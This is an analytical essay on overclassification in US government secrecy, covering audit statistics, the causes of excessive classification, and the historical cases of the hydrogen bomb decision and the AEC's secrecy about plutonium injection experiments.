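FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the audit as "a snapshot of classification activity throughout the government". ISOO's director also thought the problems reflected the classification system as a whole. The carelessness may well have been general, but the audit's percentages can't be applied to all classified records. Agencies picked these records out of public files because somebody thought they were sensitive, which should make mistakes rarer than in a random batch of old documents. Yet many dated from the 1940s and 1950s, which makes continued secrecy harder to justify than for a recent document. The first bias lowers the audit's error rate and the second raises it, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

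### Inspections of newer documents

In 2013, the Defense Department's inspector general examined a more typical sample of 220 classified documents and found "classification discrepancies" in 70 percent of them, including mistakes in every email. Most of the discrepancies were clerical, although people sometimes quote these numbers to show that overclassification is rampant. Fifty-two percent of the documents had an error in the block of text that identifies who classified the document and on what authority. A document with such an error may still contain information that should be secret.

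The more relevant figure is the 23 documents, about 10 percent, that the office considered "misclassified or over-classified". If the 220 were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 15 percent. However, the inspector general explained how the office sampled classification guides but not how it sampled the documents. The office also described "several instances of misclassification and a few instances of over-classification", so it considered fewer than 23 documents overclassified, perhaps far fewer.

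One of the few examples of overclassification was a template that was automatically marked Secret, although its only content was that there was nothing significant to report. In another document, the writer had classified an analysis of a publicly available report on corruption without citing any authority to do so.

The review may also have missed cases. It used a definition supplied by ISOO, which counts information as overclassified only if it fails one of the order's legal standards. In FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, Steven Aftergood objected that the office had studied how officials classify but ignored what they classify and why. He wanted the report withdrawn and redone. His objection is strongest for derivative documents, because a reviewer who checks a marking against an overbroad guide will find nothing wrong.

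Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office had found more to question at the Pentagon a few years earlier. For *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), they examined 111 documents from five offices under the secretary of defense and questioned the classification of 29, or 26 percent. They did not choose the documents at random, and a questionable decision may prove correct once somebody explains it, so the difference doesn't show that the Pentagon improved between 2006 and 2013.

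ISOO's own inspections in fiscal 2024 covered 161 documents at five agencies and found errors in 34 percent. The most common error was a missing list of sources. Inspectors also check whether documents are over- or underclassified, but ISOO published no separate figure for those errors. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets and produced few of their own.

ISOO reviewed nine classification guides that year, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Eight were deficient, but this is not strong evidence of overclassification because the faults were of very different kinds. Two guides lacked a signature or did not properly identify the responsible official, two did not give a classification level for each item, and one did not properly specify when secrecy would end. The last fault could easily keep information secret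 too long, but a missing signature does not affect whether the information is dangerous to publish. A guide can also be signed, dated and complete and still classify far too much. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2022 that inaccurate or incomplete guides raise the risk of both over- and underclassification, as reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022).

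### Whether officials agree with one another

Another approach is to check whether officials classify similar information the same way. If one office marks a fact Secret and another leaves it unclassified, at least one of them has made a mistake, even if an outsider can't tell which.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Renato Rocha Souza, Flavio Codeço Coelho, Rohan Shah and Matthew Connelly used nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s to test whether machine-learning models could predict from a cable's features whether officials had classified it. Cables about international negotiations or military operations were more likely to be classified, as were messages between senior people. The models could identify 90 percent of the classified cables while wrongly flagging fewer than 11 percent of the unclassified ones.

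This suggests that officials were fairly consistent, since a model could not have learned the pattern from cables stamped at random. But the models learned from the officials' own decisions, so they could not show whether those decisions were right. If diplomats needlessly classified nearly every cable about fishing negotiations, a model would learn to do the same and score well. A cable that an official sensibly left unclassified would then appear as an exception.

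The researchers therefore looked at cases where the model and the officials disagreed. They found many examples of both overclassification and underclassification, and called for studies of how often officials agree about the same material. Reviewers can use these disagreements to decide which cables to check, but a person still has to judge each one. The collection also left out cables that were still unreleased, which presumably included many of the most sensitive. So the study does not estimate what percentage of cables were overclassified, and its results from the 1970s may not apply to a modern agency that mostly writes email.

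In the Pentagon's 2013 review, more than 60 percent of the derivative classifiers questioned had seen similar information classified at different levels. Most of them then used the higher level in their own documents. That is the safe choice for the person writing, but one office's excessive caution can then spread to others that copy from it.

### Counts and costs since 2017

Agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones in fiscal 2017. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in September 2026 that there had been no government-wide count since. The Information Security Oversight Office stopped publishing the count because the agencies' data were so poor.

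ISOO had already warned in its *2000 Report to the President* (2001) that the move from paper to electronic records was making its sampling systems obsolete. Agencies had once counted only "finished products", such as a completed report. ISOO later asked them to include emails, blogs and wiki pages, so the totals could rise even if agencies kept no more information secret. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that parts of the Defense Department used different assumptions about what to count, and the inspector general found the same problem in 2013. When ISOO dropped the figures from its fiscal 2018 report, its director told the president that modernizing the data would be "a multi-year project".

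Changes in the old counts of classification decisions are also hard to interpret. Agencies made more than 230,000 original decisions a year in the mid-2000s, and the 2016 total was the lowest on record, but FAS (2017) cautioned against reading too much into the fall. In 2017, original decisions rose by almost half while derivative decisions declined. One original decision may cover a single measurement or everything about a weapon, so a drop in the count could mean that officials were classifying less or that they were writing broader rules.

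Even a perfect count of classification decisions would not show how many were wrong. *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification* (Aftergood, 2006) gives the example of the annual intelligence budget total, which House Republicans and the White House kept secret although the 9/11 Commission had concluded that it should be public. ISOO's statistics did not distinguish that decision from one that protected an agent's name.

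Cost figures have deteriorated in the same way. The last comprehensive estimate ISOO published was $18.39 billion for fiscal 2017, $1.5 billion more than the year before, according to the National Archives. Agencies would have spent some of that money on guards, locks and secure computers even if they had classified nothing.

For fiscal 2024, the only secrecy cost ISOO reported was that of investigating people for security clearances. Agencies put that cost at $1.5 billion in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting. If the government can't say within a factor of two or three what it spends on clearance investigations, no one can calculate precisely what unnecessary secrets cost.

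### How common overclassification is

Reviewers who read documents have found fewer wrongly classified ones than the well-known estimates suggest. About an eighth of the withdrawn historical records were clearly improper after weighting the groups, or 29 percent if questionable records are included. At the Pentagon in 2013, the share was at most about a tenth. The reviewers applied the legal standard, which most documents can meet fairly easily, and largely accepted the agencies' classification guides. Haave and Kean could still be right that half or three-quarters of secrets serve no good purpose, but nobody has tested that.

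The evidence indicates that overclassification is routine and affects a very large number of documents, even if the percentage is small. If only 1 percent of the derivative classification decisions reported for fiscal 2017 were wrong, that would be about 490,000 mistakes.

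## Why classification grows

Former officials, commissions and outside critics have proposed many reasons why agencies classify more than they need to. Some of these would lead agencies to produce more secret documents about subjects that are already secret, while others would lead them to classify new subjects.

The number of classified documents seems to have grown much faster than the number of classified subjects. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*, original classification decisions fell from 137,005 in fiscal 1998 to 58,501 in fiscal 2017, while derivative decisions rose from about 7 million to 49 million. The Federation of American Scientists thought the record low in original decisions in 2016 probably reflected a real narrowing of official secrecy under Obama. Neither trend was steady, though. Original decisions peaked at 351,150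 in 2004 and derivative decisions at 95 million in 2012, so any theory based on permanent features of bureaucracies must also explain the declines.

### Unequal penalties

Officials can lose their careers for releasing a harmful secret but rarely face consequences for classifying harmless information. Elizabeth Goitein, who co-directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, told senators that this imbalance gives officials a strong incentive to classify (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2023). A House subcommittee had found the same at the Pentagon in 1958, and a former FBI official called it a truism that "no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying".

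The formal penalties for overclassification have become harsher. Nixon's order allowed a reprimand for repeated abuse. Carter's added suspension and removal for officials who overclassified knowingly, and Obama's also covers negligence. Yet as far as Goitein could tell, no official has ever lost a job or the authority to classify for overclassifying. An agency would have to detect overclassification before it could punish anyone, and in fiscal 2017 almost a quarter of the relevant agencies reviewed no documents in their self-inspections.

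Suppose an official is deciding whether to classify an accident report. In this example, which uses invented numbers, releasing the report carries a 0.001 chance of blame, which would harm the official by 1,000 units. Classifying it takes 0.01 units of effort. For society, release would cause an expected harm of 0.5 units and bring a public benefit of 3 units.

| | Cost of releasing | Cost of classifying | Better choice |
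|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.01 | Classify |
| Society | 0.5 | 3 | Release |

The official gives up 0.01 units to avoid an expected loss of 1, but society ends up 2.5 units worse off than if the official had released the report. The official does not consider the public benefit, so they would make the same choice if that benefit were 300.

A penalty for overclassification would change the official's calculation only if someone enforced it. If auditors caught one wrongly classified document in 100, the penalty would have to exceed 99 units for the official to prefer release. If they caught one in 10,000, it would have to exceed 9,900 units, nearly ten times the blame for a harmful disclosure.

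Goitein and Shapiro (2011), in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, proposed changing every term in the official's calculation. Classifiers would fill in a short electronic form explaining each decision, which would raise the 0.01. Inspectors general would audit individual classifiers, and those who kept failing would face escalating consequences. Agencies would also promise not to punish people who left information unmarked when its status was ambiguous, which would lower the expected blame. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), a reply to the proposal, called a pilot project sensible but doubted that written explanations would necessarily reduce classification. An official who sincerely fears a leak can easily write a sentence saying so. The forms might do more good by giving auditors something to check.

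The official also has a reason to be cautious, because the government can't take back a disclosure but can still release a secret next year. Goitein accepts that releasing real secrets can get people killed. Suppose the expected harm of 0.5 is really a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 5, and that waiting a year would reveal whether the danger is real but reduce the public benefit by only 0.1. Releasing the report now is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Waiting, and then releasing it only if it proves safe, is worth 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61, which is slightly better. But this requires somebody to review the report after a year. Agencies are very unlikely to review a document before it is 25 years old unless someone requests it, and the public gets no benefit from the report until it is reviewed and released.

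Haste may explain as much overclassification as fear does. Former officials from the defense secretary's office told the Project on National Security Reform, an independent study that Congress had ordered, that they classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision because checking each paper took too long. Goitein and Shapiro add that many classified computer systems fill in a default marking, so a user can classify an email with a few clicks. Fear and haste call for different remedies. Penalties might do little to deter someone who classifies without thinking, but a different default setting might help a lot.

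Employees rarely challenge such mistakes formally, least of all in intelligence agencies. The Pentagon accounted for 677 of the 721 formal challenges in fiscal 2017, while six of the main intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, together reported three. Intelligence officers may fear making trouble, or they may settle disputes informally, which would not appear in the count.

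The imbalance in penalties existed in 1958 and still existed in 2017. It can explain why officials lean toward secrecy, but not why the number of secret documents rose and fell so much.

### Copying and digital volume

In fiscal 2017, officials made about 840 derivative classification decisions for each original one. This ratio measures how often classification decisions are copied, not how often they are wrong. It would be the same whether 840 documents repeated a correct decision to classify a coastal radar's blind spot or a mistaken decision to classify the color of the radar's paint. The ratio had been about 1,400 to one the year before, but the drop is not evidence that markings became much more accurate.

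Copying classification markings into new documents multiplies the original classifiers' mistakes and can hide where they came from. Goitein and Shapiro report that in one typical year of inspections, 18 percent of documents had no line naming a classifier or source. Another 14 percent cited "multiple sources", but inspectors could not find the list of those sources. A reader who doubts one of these markings cannot tell which original decision to challenge.

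A simpler explanation for the growth is that people write more. An engineer who once wrote a single memo about the blind spot may now send thirty emails about it, each with its own marking. The count of derivative classifications rose from 23 million in fiscal 2008 to 55 million in fiscal 2009. Such a sudden jump probably reflects how agencies counted emails more than any change in what they wanted to hide.

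Published counts of classification decisions do not show whether agencies have become more secretive, because they leave out how many unclassified documents the agencies produced. If an agency classifies 10 percent of its 1 million documents and later 10 percent of 5 million, its count of secret documents grows fivefold although its staff are no more inclined to classify. The increase in digital documents could therefore account for most of the growth in classification, though default markings on classified networks may also have raised the share of documents classified.

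A vague classification guide can bring new subjects under secrecy, whereas accurately copying a classified fact does not. In a 2005 guide, the State Department told staff to classify information about certain international disputes if its release "might cause or revive conflict or controversy, inflame emotions", or otherwise harm US interests. Goitein argues that language this broad effectively turns the user into an original classifier. A diplomat who applies it to a new dispute creates a new secret, but the statistics record a derivative decision. The range of secret subjects may therefore have narrowed less than the falling number of original decisions suggests.

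### Outdated guides

Guides also carry old judgments into new documents. Suppose the manufacturer publishes the radar's range in 2030, but the 2026 guide still lists it as Secret. Engineers who follow the guide after that will mark new documents Secret if they include the range, even though it is public.

In fiscal 2008, 67 percent of the classification guides agencies were using had gone at least five years without an update, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program*. Inspectors that year questioned the classification of more than a quarter of the documents they examined, but this does not show that old guides were to blame. A ten-year-old guide may still be accurate if the weapon it covers is in service and nobody has discovered the weapon's weaknesses.

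In the review that ended in 2017, agencies examined 2,865 classification guides, cancelled 221 and consolidated 533, but merging two guides does not make any of the facts in them public. The new guide at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is probably a better model. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), the agency now requires officials to write down why they are classifying something and what damage disclosure would do, and to supply an unclassified way of saying it. A later reader can then check whether the reason still holds.

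Bad guidance can cause too much secrecy even when everyone follows it carefully. In fiscal 2017 agencies released only 55 percent of the pages they reviewed at the 25-year mark. The Information Security Oversight Office had given their reviewers high scores for accuracy, so it concluded that they were probably applying overly cautious guidance correctly. If that is right, training or punishing individual reviewers would not help much.

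### Agency vetoes over release

Generally, only the agency that classified information may declassify it. A 1990 report on the radar might contain a CIA estimate of enemy aircraft, a diplomatic message and a paragraph about nuclear weapons, so the Air Force can't release the whole report by itself. It sends the report to each of the other agencies, usually one after another, which Goitein says often takes years.

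Each extra reviewer lowers the odds of release. If four agencies each approve 80 percent of documents and decide independently, all four will approve only about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Agencies frequently use a "pass-fail" method, which makes the effect worse. A reviewer who finds one word that still needs protection stops reading and withholds the whole document, which generally isn't reviewed again until it is 50 years old. Congress slowed the process further in 1998 by requiring a line-by-line search for nuclear information unless an agency decides that the records are highly unlikely to contain any.

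When a member of the public requests a specific document, reviewers usually black out the sensitive parts rather than withhold the whole document. In fiscal 2017, agencies granted 51 percent of these requests in full and 40 percent in part. The Information Security Oversight Office attributes the high release rate to this more precise method, though people probably also request documents they expect to get. The reviews are also slow. At the end of the year, 20,556 requests had been open for more than twelve months, about 50 percent more than a year earlier, and nearly all requests needed the opinion of at least one other agency.

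The vetoes have a sensible purpose, because an Air Force reviewer may not know that an innocent-looking sentence identifies a CIA informant. Inspectors who grade declassification work mark a reviewer down for missing another agency's secret, but also for sending papers to agencies that have no right to withhold them. Other causes of the delays include staff shortages and the time agencies spend on FOIA lawsuits.

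Vetoes on declassification let the number of secrets grow even in years when officials create fewer of them. They can also keep a subject secret long after the official who classified it would have been willing to discuss it.

### The mosaic argument

Some facts that are harmless on their own are dangerous when combined. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and agencies have often relied on it to resist FOIA requests. It can extend secrecy to new subjects even when officials are honest, because it gives them a reason to withhold information that would fail the damage test by itself.

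Suppose an attacker could work out a radar's blind spot from the height of its mast, a map of nearby hills and an accident report on a plane that the controllers missed. Withholding any one of the three would protect the secret. But the official deciding what to classify doesn't know which of them the attacker already has, so the cautious choice is to withhold everything the Air Force controls, including accident reports. Checking every combination of facts is hardly practical, since twenty facts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

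The mosaic theory's premise, that intelligence agencies combine seemingly innocuous facts, is correct. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as a statement of fact. In 1982 the FBI's director described a test called "Operation Mosaic". Judge Williams recounted in a federal appeals court opinion that the test concerned seemingly innocuous information released under FOIA. American intelligence agencies combine facts too. In 2005 they opened a center to collect freely available material, including foreign news reports, websites and slogans on T-shirts. Other countries' agencies presumably do the same.

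In 2005, David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, wrote a detailed study of the theory that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination. He accepted that they can, but told WNYC Studios that the argument could apply to "pretty much anything" and is almost impossible to rebut. The person requesting a document would have to prove that no adversary anywhere could combine it with something else. Pozen thought this made the theory attractive to agencies whose other reasons for withholding documents were weak.

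His most serious example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the September 11 attacks, the government closed an entire category of deportation hearings to the press and public, arguing that details from them might help terrorists. The court accepted this without examining the hearings one by one, and said it could not itself see the mosaic the details might form. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, by contrast, a reporter asked for summary statistics on FBI searches whose targets the bureau did not immediately notify. The government argued that criminals could use the figures to adjust their methods. The judge considered how this would work, found the argument too weak, and ordered the release.

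Pozen knew of no other FOIA case in which the government had lost with a mosaic argument. But the government wins most national security cases whatever it argues, so the mosaic argument may not explain those wins. Agencies began using the theory more aggressively after September 11, according to the summary on the Yale Law Journal's *David E. Pozen* page. They may have been exploiting it or reacting to an enemy whose methods they did not understand.

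Judges often know less about intelligence than the agencies do, and Pozen agreed that they should generally defer, but he wanted them to keep testing whether the threat was realistic, as the judge did in *Gerstein*. A judge could, for instance, ask the agency to describe in private one damaging combination and explain which piece is still missing from public sources. This would not catch combinations nobody has thought of, but it would stop an agency from withholding a whole category of records without giving a single example of a harmful combination.

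### Secrets as a source of power

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in the early twentieth century that every bureaucracy strengthens its experts' position "by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret". If only one agency knows something, everyone else has to consult it. Moynihan thought American agencies treated secrets as assets and would share them only in exchange for other agencies' secrets.

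Goitein and Shapiro cite former intelligence officers who told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, which belonged to a different office, could not see it. They also cite a general who told one expert that he read only papers marked Top Secret, and Rodney McDaniel, the Reagan official who thought only 10 percent of classification protected real secrets. McDaniel put the share that protected "bureaucratic turf" at up to 90 percent. His two figures probably come from a single guess, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

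Agencies also fail to share information because their computers are incompatible. The Counterterrorism Center drew on dozens of databases whose networks could not communicate with one another. Goitein acknowledges this but argues that agencies would probably have fixed the computers if they had cared more about sharing.

Most rivalry of this kind restricts information that the public could not see anyway, but it makes new subjects secret when officials use classification to win an argument. A former CIA officer described moving an operation into a restricted channel as a "tried-and-true" way to get around a critic inside the government. Objections then become secret too, or are never written because the people who would have raised them don't know the operation exists.

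Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation that limits what people may know rather than what they may do, and this offers a reason for its growth over time. In *Secrecy* (1998), he traced much of the American system to the spring of 1917, when Congress debated the Espionage Act. According to the summary in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the rules then accumulated as other regulations do. One likely reason is that officials have a strong motive to add a rule after discovering a spy, but little motive to remove one in a quiet year. A factory owner can also read an ordinary regulation and lobby for its repeal, whereas people outside the government usually don't know which facts a secrecy rule withholds, so they have less basis for objecting.

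This account of how rules accumulate is persuasive, but it makes reversal look harder than it has sometimes been. Agencies declassified about 400 million pages in two years under Clinton's 1995 order. The executive branch began most of that effort, and Congress resisted much of it, even though openness should have given Congress more power. Majorities in both houses opposed publishing the total intelligence budget in 1997. Steven Aftergood attributed this resistance to a strain of conservative thought that distrusted openness. Bureaucratic self-interest can't be the whole explanation if presidents and parties make this much difference.

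### Concealing error

Some officials classify information to avoid embarrassment, and the executive order's ban on doing so is very hard to enforce. They may hide relatively few documents this way, but those documents cover the subjects the public most needs to know about, such as failures and the warnings that preceded them.

The best-known testimony comes from Erwin Griswold, who as solicitor general in 1971 asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Griswold wrote in 1989 that the classifiers' main concern was "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another". Senator John Kerry said much the same about files on missing American soldiers. However, both men had read papers from bitter controversies, where embarrassment was more likely. Coolidge's committee had also found no cases of concealment at the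 Pentagon in 1956.

Routine caution can also produce secrecy that looks like concealment. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, had officials clear his personal journal before he left office, and they deleted almost nothing. Weinstein's *The Cult of Secrecy* recounts that years later, Energy Department reviewers blacked out many passages, including one about taking his children trick-or-treating on Halloween. That passage probably would not have embarrassed anyone. Reviewers could withhold a record of a failed test out of the same routine caution, without intending to hide the failure.

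One way to tell the difference is to compare what an agency releases with what it withholds about the same subject. In the late 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted Congress to fund El Salvador's government, officials released part of a CIA report saying that Salvadoran officers had promised to punish human rights abuses. According to Goitein and Shapiro, they withheld the report's conclusion that the government was "incapable of undertaking a real crackdown on the death squads". A general rule of secrecy about El Salvador would have covered both passages, so the selective release suggests that officials were protecting their case for aid. But they had a possible defense, since publishing a blunt judgment about an ally could have damaged foreign relations.

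## When technical secrecy spread to risks and policy decisions

Nuclear weapons are a better test than the Salvadoran report of whether secrecy about a technology spreads to other subjects, because the report was about politics from the start. The first nuclear secrets were facts of physics, and officials had a very good reason to keep them.

### From the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Act

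Scientists asked for nuclear secrecy before the government did. After the discovery of fission in 1938, some physicists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb and wanted their colleagues to stop publishing. Others thought secrecy would damage science. *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, a National Interest article on Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), describes this dispute. Wellerstein's book is the main scholarly work on the history of American nuclear secrecy.

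The Army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project. Its director, General Leslie Groves, told most workers only what their jobs required and hid the project's purpose from nearly all of Congress. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. During the war it was hard to separate the technical secret from the policy, since the enemy would have learned about the atomic bomb from a public debate over using it.

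Secrecy kept people inside the Manhattan Project from hearing one another's doubts. By 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime science, feared a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union and wanted to approach Moscow before the war ended. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), they hid these fears from the project's scientists. None of the scientists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, expressed doubts about studying an even larger weapon.

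In November 1945 a committee led by the chemist Richard Tolman advised Groves on what to release. Tolman's committee thought that the country would gain, in years rather than decades, from publishing much of what it still had to hide, according to the *ACHRE Report*, published in 1995 by the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

Congress was more cautious. The bomb posed such a unique threat to humanity that its secrets seemed to need a special legal category, according to D'Agostino's (2021) summary of the reasoning in an article on Wellerstein's book. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act had a section on disseminating information. After newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946, Congress rewrote that section to control information instead and created Restricted Data, the "born secret" category. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) reports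 that the government applied this category as recently as 2001 to information that private individuals had produced on their own.

The Atomic Energy Act put a single new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of the weapons program and much of the related medical research, and let it decide what the public could learn about both. That made it easy for the AEC to use classification to protect its reputation as well as its bomb designs, even though the legal definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention advisers' opinions, injured workers or lawsuits.

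### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, which the scientists called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, so designers can make the explosion larger by adding more. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and Senator Brien McMahon pressed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

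Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight opposed an all-out program to build it. Six of them thought the United States should never build it because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to hold back only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same. The six also argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could already answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs.

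The advisers tried to make this argument public. Conant, then president of Harvard, asked early in the discussion whether the government could declassify the fact that it was considering such a weapon, along with its expected effects. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the president could announce it, but privately doubted that he would. The committee, whose members knew the physics, thought it could be separated from the policy, and recommended releasing enough information for a public statement of policy. The statement could name deuterium as the main source of energy, describe the scale of the destruction and explain that the bomb had no known civilian use. It would leave out how the bomb was ignited and the role of tritium, another form of hydrogen.

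The five AEC commissioners largely agreed. In their November 9 memorandum to Truman (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), they advised him that the general principles were so well known that discussing them would reveal no secrets. They considered public discussion unavoidable and desirable, and warned that it would be based on leaks and conjecture unless the president provided facts. They also mentioned that about ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. Three commissioners opposed building the bomb at that time. The other two wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first, but if those failed and the country went ahead, they too wanted the government to announce the decision publicly.

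Both supporters and opponents of the bomb made serious arguments for silence. Karl Compton, a physicist who chaired the Pentagon's research board and favored the bomb, worried that a public debate would alert the Soviets to the American project. Hans Bethe, who opposed the bomb, feared that a controversy would push the Soviets into a race. Leo Szilard, who also opposed it, thought the public was not yet ready to judge. Compton's and Bethe's fears were reasonable, though the commissioners believed that Soviet scientists already knew the ideas and that nobody could hide an all-out American program.

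On November 18 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story about the bomb, after a senator accidentally mentioned it on television. In response, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to speak about it in public. Galison and Bernstein conclude that he wanted to decide without public discussion. More stories appeared in January and outsiders began to argue about the bomb, but the scientists who had advised the government apparently obeyed the order. When McMahon complained to Truman about leaks, Truman replied that the best plan for both of them was "silence on the subject".

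Truman could hear both sides, because the AEC had sent him its advisers' report and the bomb's supporters also wrote to him. But voters, most of Congress and the scientists the government hoped to recruit could not weigh the advice. They also didn't learn how little the military had worked out. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee linking the AEC to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, admitted privately that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use the bomb or what it would add to existing weapons.

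On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that the AEC would continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". His short statement, in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), does not mention that the AEC's advisers had opposed the project. The same day, he wrote to Lilienthal asking that nobody release further official information about the project without his approval, according to the archive's description of the letter in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023).

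The advisers' objections stayed secret after this announcement, although the security case for withholding them was now weaker. Publishing them before January 31 would have confirmed that the United States was considering the bomb, but the announcement itself had since made that public.

Some of the strategic objections did contain sensitive facts. In December the physicist Lee DuBridge, one of the six, estimated that each hydrogen bomb would take the resources of eight atomic bombs, four for its fissionable material and four for the reactor time needed to make its tritium. That estimate would have interested Soviet physicists. The moral objections take up only a page or two and depend on little more than the rough size of the explosion. Officials could have published them with a few figures removed.

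They might have withheld them for a diplomatic reason, since Moscow could have quoted leading American scientists comparing their own country's new weapon to genocide. That harm is real, and harm to foreign relations can justify classification today. But it comes from people learning what the advisers thought, not how the bomb worked.

Part of the advice against the hydrogen bomb became public in 1954, when Oppenheimer had to defend his security clearance, partly because he had opposed the bomb. At the hearing, he read aloud a passage by Fermi and Rabi, saying he was sure it had "no security value", and the AEC published the transcript that June. The full report took about 25 years to appear. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York described it as recently declassified.

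Critics sometimes exaggerate how much was secret. The Moynihan Commission's historical appendix claims that the facts of nuclear weapons and the probabilities of nuclear war were "altogether withheld from the public". Yet Bethe published two articles about the hydrogen bomb in April 1950, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control*, a collection of technical and background information, the same year. People could debate the bomb in 1950, but only after Truman had made his decision, and without being able to read his advisers' written case against the bomb.

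An open debate might not have changed the outcome. The Joint Chiefs wanted the bomb, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see how to persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. Conant thought a decision to build the bomb would last only if the country accepted it morally, but Truman's order kept anyone from finding out beforehand whether the country would.

### Human experiments and the 1947 memo

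In the hydrogen bomb case, a president restricted discussion of a policy. The AEC's records on human experiments are a clearer example of officials extending secrecy to their own possible wrongdoing.

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the nuclear program injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body retains and excretes it. During the war the existence of plutonium was secret, so any record of the injections had to be secret too. That reason for secrecy mostly disappeared in August 1945, when the government described plutonium in the Smyth Report, its public account of the bomb project. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the project's deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a paper on two of the patients because he thought it contained only what the existing guide allowed officials to disclose.

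The AEC, which was about to take over the project, soon reversed his decision. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC's Reaction* quotes a declassification officer who, in February 1947, called the paper "the most dangerous" because it described experiments on people. The officer thought the public would react badly to its coldly scientific tone, and that the doctors and the government could face "a devastating lawsuit" unless the doctors had the right legal documents. The AEC reclassified the paper in March.

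On April 17 Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this judgment about one paper into a general rule. He wrote in a memo that the AEC should release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that staff should classify such documents as Secret. The wording became widely known only in December 1994, when the presidential panel released the memo and newspapers covered it, including the Deseret News in *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

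By May 1947 the declassification section had stretched the rule, treating routine checks on plant workers and accidental exposures as human experiments. Another officer, Colonel Cooney, objected that only deliberately putting material into someone's body needed to be secret. In September Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed classifying all documents about known medical or public health hazards as Confidential. His proposed definition of "unclassified" excluded medical reports that might cause "mass hysteria" among employees or the public. This was only a proposal, but it shows how quickly an official could extend secrecy from bomb design to the dangers of working near a bomb.

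The AEC's insurance and public relations staff also reviewed medical reports before declassification, at least until April 1949. *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes a 1948 memo in which officials argued against releasing one study because labor unions could use it to demand extra pay for hazardous work, and because it might help injured workers' lawyers.

Scientists inside the program disputed these decisions. In July 1947 the directors of the biology and health divisions at Argonne National Laboratory said that releasing the plutonium papers would not harm the national interest. The AEC still withheld them, on the grounds that the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment. The next year Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, protested that the only thing in a chapter under review that could count as human experimentation was measuring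 a man's height.

The AEC's own ethical rules gave it a reason to keep secret the human experiments that had not met them. In letters written in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that such experiments offer the patient some hope of benefit, and then that the patient give informed consent in writing. The AEC would declassify earlier experiments only if they had met these conditions, and none of the seventeen plutonium injections carried out before Wilson's letters had. A longer report on the injections, finished in 1950, was not available to the public until 1971, even though widely used plutonium safety procedures were based on its data.

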